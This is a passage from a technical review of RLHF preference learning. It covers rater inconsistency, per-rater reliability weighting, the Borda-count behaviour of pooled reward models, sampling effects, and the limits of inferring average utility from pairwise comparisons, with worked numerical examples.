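inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings)

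A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. People with lower ratios, whose ratings were more consistent within a theme, tended to give higher harm ratings. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

The researchers imitated a developer with a small budget by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters are more permissive, averaging many ratings doesn't cancel out their errors.

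However, the cut was at the median, so it removed half the raters rather than a few careless ones. Keeping any half would change some close votes, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with a random half. An appendix reports 17 changed labels when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't give the total number of prompts, so readers can't check these counts against the 18.6%.

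The ratio also has a more basic problem, which is that it counts variation within a theme as inconsistency. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should rate them differently. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt that mentions self-harm has zero variance on that theme and counts as perfectly consistent. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from the measure itself.

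Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that existing statistical models can already account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. They reply that the types need different treatments, because an answer with no preference behind it contains nothing to recover, whereas a constructed preference gives some information about a particular wording. Another objection is that the errors average out over many ratings. They deny this because the errors seem to go in one direction, but that reply depends on the strength of the evidence from the ratio.

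The researchers argue against inattention as the explanation, since the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the prompt. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. They accept that verifiable rewards and AI feedback may make human ratings less important, but note that human judgments still shape what counts as acceptable, helpful or safe.

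The study largely concedes that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models. It did not train a reward model on the filtered data and leaves open whether filtering would improve one. It therefore gives good reasons to repeat some questions, but not yet to discard half the raters.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreement may come from forcing people to choose a single answer. A person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) open *Hidden Consensus* with this example and argue that picking a single winning answer discards others that people also accept.

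In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged each prompt, marking as many responses acceptable as they wished. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of those three people.

The 79% figure follows almost entirely from how often people said yes. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority winners. The study therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but the 79% figure doesn't show that they share an understanding of which ones. Someone who accepts two answers may also strongly prefer one of them. And a reward model gives the runner-up a score too, possibly a high one, rather than discarding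 it as Chua and colleagues' description of RLHF suggests.

Forced choices make rater error harder to measure. In 41% of the prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances. A rater who likes two answers equally but has to choose one will pick more or less at random and may pick the other next time, which looks the same as carelessness in the data.

### A separate β for each rater

The usual way to model differences in reliability is to give each rater j a separate rationality parameter βⱼ while keeping one reward function for everybody:

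P(rater j chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(βⱼ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) already learned a reliability for each rater together with a ranking of the items. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses the formula above but assumes that each rater's β is known in advance. In practice, a developer has to estimate it, usually by fitting the reward and all the β's at once to minimise

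loss(r, β) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(βⱼ · [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

where j is the rater who made each comparison. The only evidence about a rater's β is how well the shared reward predicts that rater's choices. Raters who usually side with the others get a high β, which gives them more influence on the reward, which in turn affects everybody's β. Since the overall scale is arbitrary, the developer has to fix one of the β's.

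A simple case shows how β sets the weight of a vote. Suppose the cautious answer is either 1 better or 1 worse than the bare name, and both are equally likely. A rater votes for the cautious answer with probability σ(β) if it is better and σ(−β) if it is worse. The ratio of these probabilities is

σ(β) / σ(−β) = e^β

The logarithm of a vote's likelihood ratio is β, so each vote adds β to the log-odds that the rater's choice is the better answer. If the raters' errors are independent, these contributions add up.

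Now suppose one rater with β = 3 chooses the cautious answer and nine raters with β = 0.3 choose the bare name. The single vote is worth 3 and the nine contrary votes are worth 2.7 together. The cautious answer is therefore slightly more likely to be better, with a probability of 57%. If we had set β = 1 for everyone, we would have put that probability at 0.03%. This is reasonable if the β's are right, since the one rater picks the better answer 95% of the time and each of the nine does so only 57% of the time. (If all nine had read the same mistaken article, their errors would not be independent, and even 2.7 would overstate their evidence.)

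Estimating β well takes many choices per rater. Suppose a rater has β = 1 and compares ten pairs of responses whose rewards differ by 1. The rater will pick the better response about seven times, but six or nine would not be unusual. Six gives an estimated β of 0.4 and nine gives 2.2, so luck alone could make one rater's vote count five times as much as another's.

### What reliability weighting gained

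In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, a dataset with 11,824 comparisons. They assume that each comparison has a true label: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. They model each rater with a table instead of a single β. The table gives the probability that the rater chooses each label, given the true one, so it can describe, for example, somebody who calls too many comparisons a tie.

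The algorithm alternates between using the current tables to estimate the probability of each true label and using those probabilities to update the tables. When the estimates settle, the method discards the comparisons it classifies as ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a comparison gets a weight of 0.51 if they split 3–2 and 0.88 if they are unanimous.

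Huang and colleagues added this procedure to DPO and two similar training methods, using two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared each result with training on a simple average of the votes. Win rates rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, and fell slightly in the other four. For DPO with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the win rate on one benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains were for a method that had been unstable on HelpSteer2, where one win rate rose from 6% to 26%, still below the 37% that the model scored before the researchers trained it.

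These results suggest that the procedure usually helps, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing which raters are reliable. The share of comparisons treated as ties, and therefore discarded, rose from 12% to about 30% in both datasets. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgment of a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still helped there, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from dropping contested comparisons. In MultiPref, most of the raters with very low reliability scores had simply judged few comparisons.

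The benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, so they can show that the trained model's responses improved by that judge's standards, but not whether the outvoted raters would have agreed.

### Reliability that varies by subject

A doctor may judge medical answers very well and Python code poorly. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) therefore lets β depend on the comparison as well as the rater. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes another version in which β depends on the rater's background.

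Ghafouri and colleagues' results support varying β by theme, though their measure has the problems described above. After accounting for age, education, politics and other traits, they attributed about 11% of the remaining variation in the inconsistency ratio to stable differences between people and 51% to differences between themes. The traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened out inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about them.

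Estimating a β for every person and subject would require far more data than most raters provide. In their work on PRISM, Liu and colleagues instead put people into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, and fit one β for each of the 308 combinations alongside the reward. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for all 14 groups on the first topic, although fixing a single β would have been enough. Fixing all 14 also assumes that every group judges that topic equally well. If one group is worse at it, the error affects that group's β on the other 21 topics.

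### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows each rater's β can use it before collecting data to decide who should judge which comparison. The most reliable rater available is the best choice if the developer only needs to know which response is better, but may not be if the developer also needs to know how much better it is.

The reason is that only a rater's mistakes reveal the size of the gap. The standard measure of how much one comparison tells us about the gap is its Fisher information, β² · p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better response. For a gap of 1:

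| β | Chance of choosing the better response | Information about the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most informative rater here makes a mistake about one time in twelve. A nearly perfect rater tells us less about the size of the gap than one who is barely better than chance.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the system has to learn these values by asking professors. One conference has mostly application papers and another has mostly benchmark papers. The first is the better choice if application papers are worth 8, but the second is better if they are worth only 6. A professor with β = 50 would rank the paper types the same way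 in both cases, so the system may learn more from a noisier colleague.

In their example, that noisier colleague has β = 0.01, which makes the colleague's answers too noisy to be of much use. The colleague prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if application papers are worth 8, and 50.25% of the time if they are worth 6. Telling these two values apart reliably would take about 40,000 questions, compared with fewer than 20 if β were 1.

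In simulations, Freedman and colleagues' system chose at each step whether to recommend a conference or question a professor, and which professor to question. It earned more reward than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When it couldn't choose the professor, it usually failed to find the best conference. This shows that the choice of rater can matter a lot when one of three is almost perfect and the other two are nearly useless. The comparison with the fixed-period systems is less convincing, because the researchers had those systems rely on a nearly useless professor (β = 0.01).

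Liu and colleagues used real judgments to test an algorithm that picks a comparison and a group of raters together, aiming to reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward as much as possible. They simulated asking the raters, since PRISM's participants had already given their scores. After 5,000 judgments, each reward model picked the best of the two to four responses that a participant had seen, and they looked up the participant's actual score for it.

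| Method of choosing | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both improved on random selection by between half a point and one point out of 100. The differences are statistically significant but small. Choosing only the raters helped in one case and not in the other. On a separate benchmark of easy comparisons, the gain was larger, from 79% to 91% accuracy with batches of 50. Picking raters carefully therefore seems worthwhile when judgments are expensive, but it would not greatly improve a reward model.

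### When a different opinion looks like an error

All these methods assume that raters want the same thing and differ only in how well they recognise it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave conflicts of values to other work. In one of their case studies, the "raters" are Covid-19 tests. The model fits these well because the tests differ only in how accurately they detect infection.

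Suppose ten equally careful raters compare cautious answers with bare ones. Seven of them find the cautious answer better by 1 unit of reward and choose it 73% of the time. The other three value brevity, so they find it worse by 1 and choose it 27% of the time. A model with one shared reward and a separate reliability parameter β for each rater can fit the seven perfectly with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The other three would need β = −1, but developers normally require β to be at least zero. The best available fit therefore gives them β = 0, the value for someone who chooses at random, and their votes have no effect on the reward.

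With a single β for everyone, the three dissenters would have pulled the fitted gap down to 0.37. Estimating reliability removes their influence and leaves the majority's reward of 1. Allowing a negative β would be worse, because each of their votes for a bare answer would count as evidence for the cautious one. Huang and colleagues, whose tables allow this kind of reversal, write that their true label is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but their method still treats departures from it as errors.

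Real dissenters usually agree with the majority about most things, which makes the problem harder to see. Suppose a rater shares the majority's values on 80% of comparisons and has the opposite values on the other 20%, the reward gap between the two answers is always 1, and the rater's true β is 1. This rater chooses the majority's preferred answer 64% of the time, so the fitted β is 0.57. The rater would look slightly careless to a developer, and their votes on every subject, including plain matters of fact, would count for little more than half as much as anyone else's.

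A separate β for each subject would restore the rater's full weight on the 80%, but it would also reduce the weight to zero on the subject where the rater disagrees. Modeling reliability in finer detail can therefore remove dissent more precisely.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a related failure in a language model trained on the choices of two people with conflicting preferences. A model that assumed a single rater did not capture what either person wanted. Giving each person their own β would not have solved this, because β changes how strongly a person follows the shared reward, not which reward they follow.

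Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, helps to distinguish raters who answer at random from dissenters. A rater who chooses at random gives the same answer twice half the time, while a dissenter tends to repeat the same choice. A strong dissenter who picks the bare name 95% of the time would stand out after about six repeated comparisons. A mild one who picks it 73% of the time gives matching answers 61% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from 50% takes nearly 90 repeated comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find people who answer at random but too few to rule out random answering for everyone with a mild minority opinion.

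Consistency also doesn't show that a rater understood the task. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions can't detect this, and suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the instructions. The remedy would then be to clarify the instructions rather than give one rater less weight.

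Whether to weight raters by reliability depends on why a developer consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. Weighting by reliability makes sense when raters provide evidence. If they are standing in for the designers, they should be judged by whether they agree with the designers, not with each other. If they have authority, giving one person's vote ten times the weight of another's needs a political justification, which a fitted β doesn't provide.

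The paper recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. For the South African question, raters could judge separately whether the answer names the right president and whether it should include a twenty-word caution. A developer can check the first judgment against the facts and give less weight to raters who are often wrong. The second judgment is a matter of preference, so a rater who finds the caution tiresome isn't making an error.

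## What a single reward model learns from raters who disagree

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward, without estimating a β for each rater. If the raters want different things, there is no shared reward, but training still produces a score for every response.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, and the instructions can be another. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't include which instruction the rater was following. Random error also fits the definition, because one can treat a rater's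 momentary lapse as a hidden variable.

Write z for the hidden context. The reward model learns only from how often each response wins, averaged over z:

p(y₁, y₂) = average over z of P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | z)

The results below assume unlimited comparisons, so these win rates are known exactly and more data would not fix any of the problems described.

### A grant that most users don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

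To put numbers on this, suppose that including the grant information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has the higher average utility:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

If everyone votes for what they prefer, only 20% vote to include the grant. The reward gap that fits this vote is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Boltzmann-rational users with β = 1 produce a closer vote. The high-income users choose the answer with the grant 27% of the time and the low-income users almost always do, so the grant gets 41.5% of the vote overall. The fitted gap is then −0.34, so the chatbot still learns to leave the grant out.

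Raising the low-income users' stake from 10 to 1,000 would make almost no difference, because they already choose the grant 99.995% of the time. They make too few mistakes for a reward model to infer from them how much they care.

| Users' choices | Share choosing the answer with the grant | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 52.6% | +0.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| β = 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
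| Error-free | 20% | −1.39 |

Oddly, noisier users lead to the better result here. At β = 0.1, high-income users choose almost at random, with 48% picking the answer with the grant, while 73% of low-income users pick it. The votes then reflect the difference in how much the two groups care. As users become more reliable, that difference disappears from the votes, which eventually reflect only how many users prefer each answer.

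### The Borda theorem

With two responses, the gap between their fitted rewards depends only on how the raters' votes split. With three or more, one set of rewards has to fit the votes on several pairs, and usually can't match them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting compromise follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

Under Borda's rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. The equivalent for comparisons is the Borda score, the average probability that a response wins against each of the others. By the theorem, the fitted rewards rank the responses in order of their Borda scores if the compared pairs are sampled uniformly and the reward model can give each response any number.

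The proof is short. At the minimum of the reward model's loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. For response a, this gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over every other response c. So the win rates that the model predicts for a have the same total as its actual win rates, even if the individual predictions are wrong. The right-hand side is a's Borda score multiplied by the number of other responses.

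Now add ½ to both sides, as if a had also been compared with itself and tied. Since σ(0) = ½, the left-hand side becomes f(r(a)), where

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all responses, including a

This function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa. (If the votes are so lopsided that no finite rewards minimise the loss, a small penalty on large rewards solves the problem. It adds a multiple of t to f, which still increases.)

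The proof doesn't depend on why the raters chose as they did, so it covers every kind of hidden context. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO gives the same order if we compute the reward from the trained policy in the usual way.

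The assumption that every response can receive any reward is unrealistic, because a real reward model scores them all with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a reward ranks one response above another that every rater prefers. A large neural network can represent far more reward functions than a weighted sum can, so the theorem probably describes what it learns well for responses that appear in many comparisons and less well for the rest.

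### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose three raters rank response A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. All five choose without error. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its Borda score (its average win rate) is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.7. C's score is 0.2. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward, although a majority of raters prefer A to B.

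The rewards that fit these votes best are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They get every individual win rate wrong:

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predicted win rates add up to 120%, as its actual ones do, which is all that the proof requires.

If we remove C, only the 60–40 vote between A and B remains, and A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The order of A and B has reversed without any rater changing their mind about either. The pooled reward therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a single Boltzmann-rational person satisfies.

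Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested this example on a language model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), with three colours as the options. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters with these rankings, fitted a reward model, and used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to name a favourite colour. The trained model almost always gave the colour in B's position. When they left out the third colour, it almost always gave the one in A's position. One-word answers and simulated raters match the theorem's assumptions about as closely as an experiment can, so the result shows that the training pipeline can behave as the theory predicts, but not that real chatbots often do.

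One can defend B as a good compromise because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring widely acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. The standard complaint is that the rule rewards bland responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes it as smoothing over sharp disagreement.

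Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is harder to defend. In it, 60% of people value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Response B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everybody values response C at 2. The people who value B at 1 all value A at 0.

| Response | Average utility | Majority contests won | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |
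| B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Here A is best by majority and, by a wide margin, on average, yet the fitted reward ranks B first. B's advantage comes entirely from beating C more often than A does.

Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of readers value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The remaining third value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, even though its average utility is 1 and the other two each average 1.33.

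How much this matters depends on how noisy the readers are. With β = 1, the medium summary's Borda score is 50.3% and each of the others' is 49.8%, a reward gap of about 0.01, which would hardly affect training. With error-free readers, the medium summary wins two thirds of its comparisons and its reward is 0.69 higher. It would then also win a majority vote against either alternative, so this fault isn't unique to Borda's rule.

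### Which pairs the raters compare

In an election, the list of candidates is fixed before anyone votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that RLHF has no such list, because there are far too many possible responses to list and the model that produces them changes as data comes in. A response like C can therefore appear or disappear just because a developer sampled from a different model.

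The frequency of C matters as well as its presence. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the Borda theorem still holds, with each opponent weighted by how often it is drawn. Return to the five raters, and let C make up a share q of the sampled responses, with A and B equally common. B's weighted score then exceeds A's by

0.4q − 0.1(1 − q)

The first term reflects B's better record against C, and the second reflects B's losses to A. With the raters' opinions unchanged, B gets the higher reward if q is above 20%, and A gets it if q is below 20%.

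Paraphrases can have this effect by accident. Suppose the sample contains five wordings of A, five of B and two of C, and raters are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. C makes up 17% of the sample, so A comes first. Adding one more wording of C raises its share to 23%, and B then comes first. Halpern and colleagues discuss a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

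When the vote between two responses is close, a small change in a third response's share of the sample can reverse their fitted order. In a numerical example with two equally common types of rater, Shirali and colleagues increase that share from 2% to 4%, and the response with the higher average utility falls below the other.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the problem in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the answer next to it had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's first choice. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed which one came first, so the problem doesn't require bizarre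 utilities. But people were describing their own plans, not judging which answer a chatbot should give to everyone, so we can't tell from the survey how often reward models have the problem.

#### When pairs are not sampled independently

In real datasets, the two responses in a pair often aren't drawn independently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda theorem to such data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a more general result that does apply. The fit minimises the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When one reward can't match all the votes, the fit therefore gives up accuracy on rare pairs to match common ones better.

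This is dangerous if the trained model has to choose between two responses that raters rarely compared directly. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where almost all comparisons involve a third, very common response, so the fitted order of the other two depends mostly on how often raters preferred each of them to the common one. If the language model hardly ever produces the common response, and the KL penalty keeps it rare, training has to pick between the two responses whose order is least reliable. The loss of average utility can grow exponentially with the raters' β. If the pairs are also sampled in a correlated way, the loss cannot be bounded in terms of β alone.

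These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the model produces. Reusing an old dataset to train a new model is therefore riskier than collecting fresh comparisons of the model's own responses, which brings the two sets of responses closer to matching. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the result can be when the two sets match.

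Another common practice is to generate N candidate responses and pair the best of them with a rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) proves that for some versions of this method, the fitted reward still ranks responses correctly, although its size depends on N. The proof assumes a single underlying reward. If raters disagree, whoever picks the best candidate settles part of the disagreement before the reward model is trained.

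Gölz and colleagues see the same problem in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry fit to everyone's choices. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. A model's rank can therefore depend on which models it was compared with, even with unlimited votes.

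#### One label per pair

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which also changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward to these labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the five-rater example, this puts A first. In the grant example, it turns an 80–20 vote against the grant into a unanimous one.

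*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majority preferences on every pair if each pair has only one rater. This is consistent with the five-rater example, because the majority in the data is then whatever that one person chose. If the labels contain no cycles, a flexible reward model can reproduce all of them. The label on A versus B would still favour B 40% of the time, depending on which rater the developer asked. A reward model that generalises across many similar pairs would also average over many raters, which probably brings back something like Borda's rule.

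### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted reward does rank responses by average utility. Write each person's utility for a response as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The order is correct if the deviations are independent from one response to another and have the same distribution for every response. (A mild technical condition also requires that small differences between deviations be possible.)

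To see why, suppose response A has a higher average than response B. A beats B more than half the time, because the deviations favour neither. A also does at least as well as B against any third response, because its deviations are just as widely spread around a higher average. A's Borda score is therefore higher.

The grant example does not meet this condition. The deviations for the answer with the grant are −2.2 for 80% of users and +8.8 for the other 20%, while all users agree about the answer without it.

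The condition, taken literally, almost never holds when people have different values. A person who dislikes one cautious answer will probably dislike the next one too, so the deviations aren't independent. Opinions also vary more about a polarising answer than about a bland one. The condition fits careless mistakes and small, scattered differences in taste much better.

But pooling can still rank responses correctly when the condition fails. With only two responses, it does so if the difference in reward between them is the same size for every rater. In the earlier example of seven raters who favoured caution and three who favoured brevity, the average difference is 0.4 and the fitted difference is 0.37.

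A single reward model can also rank two responses correctly but get the size of the gap between them wrong. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response by 5 and 40% prefer the other by 5. The average difference is 1, but with β = 1 the fitted gap is only 0.40. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues explain this discrepancy with a variance term that depends on how dispersed the preferences are. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and the KL penalty has weight τ = 0.2, the policy trained on the fitted gap chooses the majority's response 88% of the time, compared with 99% for the true average. Many people would prefer the milder policy when raters are this divided.

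Pooling also works well when everybody's preferences are weak compared with the noise in their choices. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities is then almost the same as averaging their utilities. The grant example with β = 0.1 is such a case. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for utilities between 0 and 1, with independently sampled responses and no KL penalty:

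(best average utility) / (average utility of the Borda winner) ≤ [(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)]²

At β = 1, a person would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 27% of the time. The bound is then 1.17, so pooling can lose at most about 15% of the achievable average utility. If that person would make such a choice only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound rises to 5.5, which allows a loss of up to about 82%.

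The fitted order is probably close to the average order for questions where raters want the same thing, such as whether a summary is accurate, because most disagreement there is error. It is most likely to fail when a response matters greatly to a few people and mildly annoys everyone else. Such cases will be common for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions. For example, most readers may see a warning about a rare drug interaction as clutter, while for a few it is the most important sentence in the answer. Averaging over thousands of raters would only make the model more consistently score the answer higher without the warning.

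### Whether average utility is the right aim

Giving less weight to intense preferences has advantages, although the examples so far present departures from average utility as mistakes. If raters choose without error, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. Every rater therefore has the same limited influence, however strongly they feel.

Suppose 99 raters find the cautious answer about South Africa better by 1, and one rater finds the bare name better by 1,000. The average favours the bare name by 9. An error-free vote favours the cautious answer by log(99), or 4.6. Most people would prefer the vote's result, especially since the 1,000 might reflect the rater's arbitrary scale or a wish to get their own way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Comparisons prevent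 raters from gaining influence just by exaggerating how much they prefer a response, though raters can still misreport which one they prefer.

The grant example has the same structure, with a minority whose strong preference has little effect on the vote. It seems different because we have good reason to believe the +10. A student may be unable to afford college without the grant, while a richer student only has to skip a paragraph. We judge this from people's circumstances, and if people choose without error, their votes give no information about it. Even if their choices are Boltzmann-rational, anonymous comparisons are not generally enough to determine the average.

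Others reject the average because it ignores how evenly utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them gives that result, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

Shirali and colleagues use a theorem to defend averaging rewards across types of rater. Raters' choices don't determine the zero point of each type's reward, so a rule for combining the rewards is well defined only if shifting those zero points can't change which response wins. They prove that, under weak assumptions, any such rule must be a weighted sum of the rewards. This excludes rules that favor the worst-off group or multiply utilities. Equal weights for everyone are then the natural choice.

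This is a good argument about what a developer can calculate from comparisons, but a weaker one about what is fair. A developer who knows from other sources which users are worse off has information that the theorem leaves out. The theorem also assumes that every type of rater turns reward into choices in the same way, which fixes how their scales relate. And it covers only rules that score a response from people's rewards for that response alone, which excludes Borda's rule because a Borda score also depends on the alternatives. Shifting the zero points of people's rewards doesn't change Borda scores, so Borda's rule is as well defined as the average once the developer has fixed which responses to compare.

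## Data that would reveal the average preference

A developer who wants to maximise average utility needs to know which response has the higher average, but anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to tell. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every algorithm that turns such comparisons into a reward ranks responses in the wrong order for some population, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers raters who choose without error. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to raters who make mistakes, including Boltzmann-rational ones.

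### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose each rater compares responses A and B once, with β = 1. In population X, everyone finds A better by 0.41. In population Y, 82% of people find A better by 1, and the other 18% find B better by 10.

Everyone in X picks A with probability σ(0.41), or 60%. In Y, the majority pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A's share of the vote is 0.82 × 0.73, which is also 60%. But the average gap in Y is

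0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 10 = −0.98

so B is better on average. An algorithm that sees only the votes has to give the same answer for both populations, and it will be wrong about one of them.

Collecting more votes on the same pair doesn't help, because a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of picking A over B in either population. Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of that 60%.

(The gaps are in units that make β equal to 1 for everyone. This assumes an answer to the problem of comparing different people's scales, as do most of the results below.)

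### Asking the same person twice

Suppose each rater makes the same comparison twice, and the errors are independent. In X, the two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. In Y, people in the majority give the same answer twice 61% of the time and people in the minority almost always do, so the overall match rate is 68%. Asking a hundred people twice would usually be enough to tell X from Y.

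Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, measures how much the probability of choosing A varies from person to person. This difference is zero in X, where all disagreement is noise, and 16 percentage points in Y.

However, this variation is in people's choice probabilities, not their utilities. Population Z is the same as Y except that the minority find B better by 4 instead of 10.

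| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same person's two answers match | 52% | 68% | 67% |
| Average gap | 0.41 for A | 0.98 for B | 0.10 for A |

Telling Y from Z would take tens of thousands of raters, even though the better response differs between them. Someone with a reward gap of 10 between the two responses picks the one they value less about once in 22,000 choices, so asking the minority to repeat the comparison a few times can show that their preference is firm but not how large the gap is.

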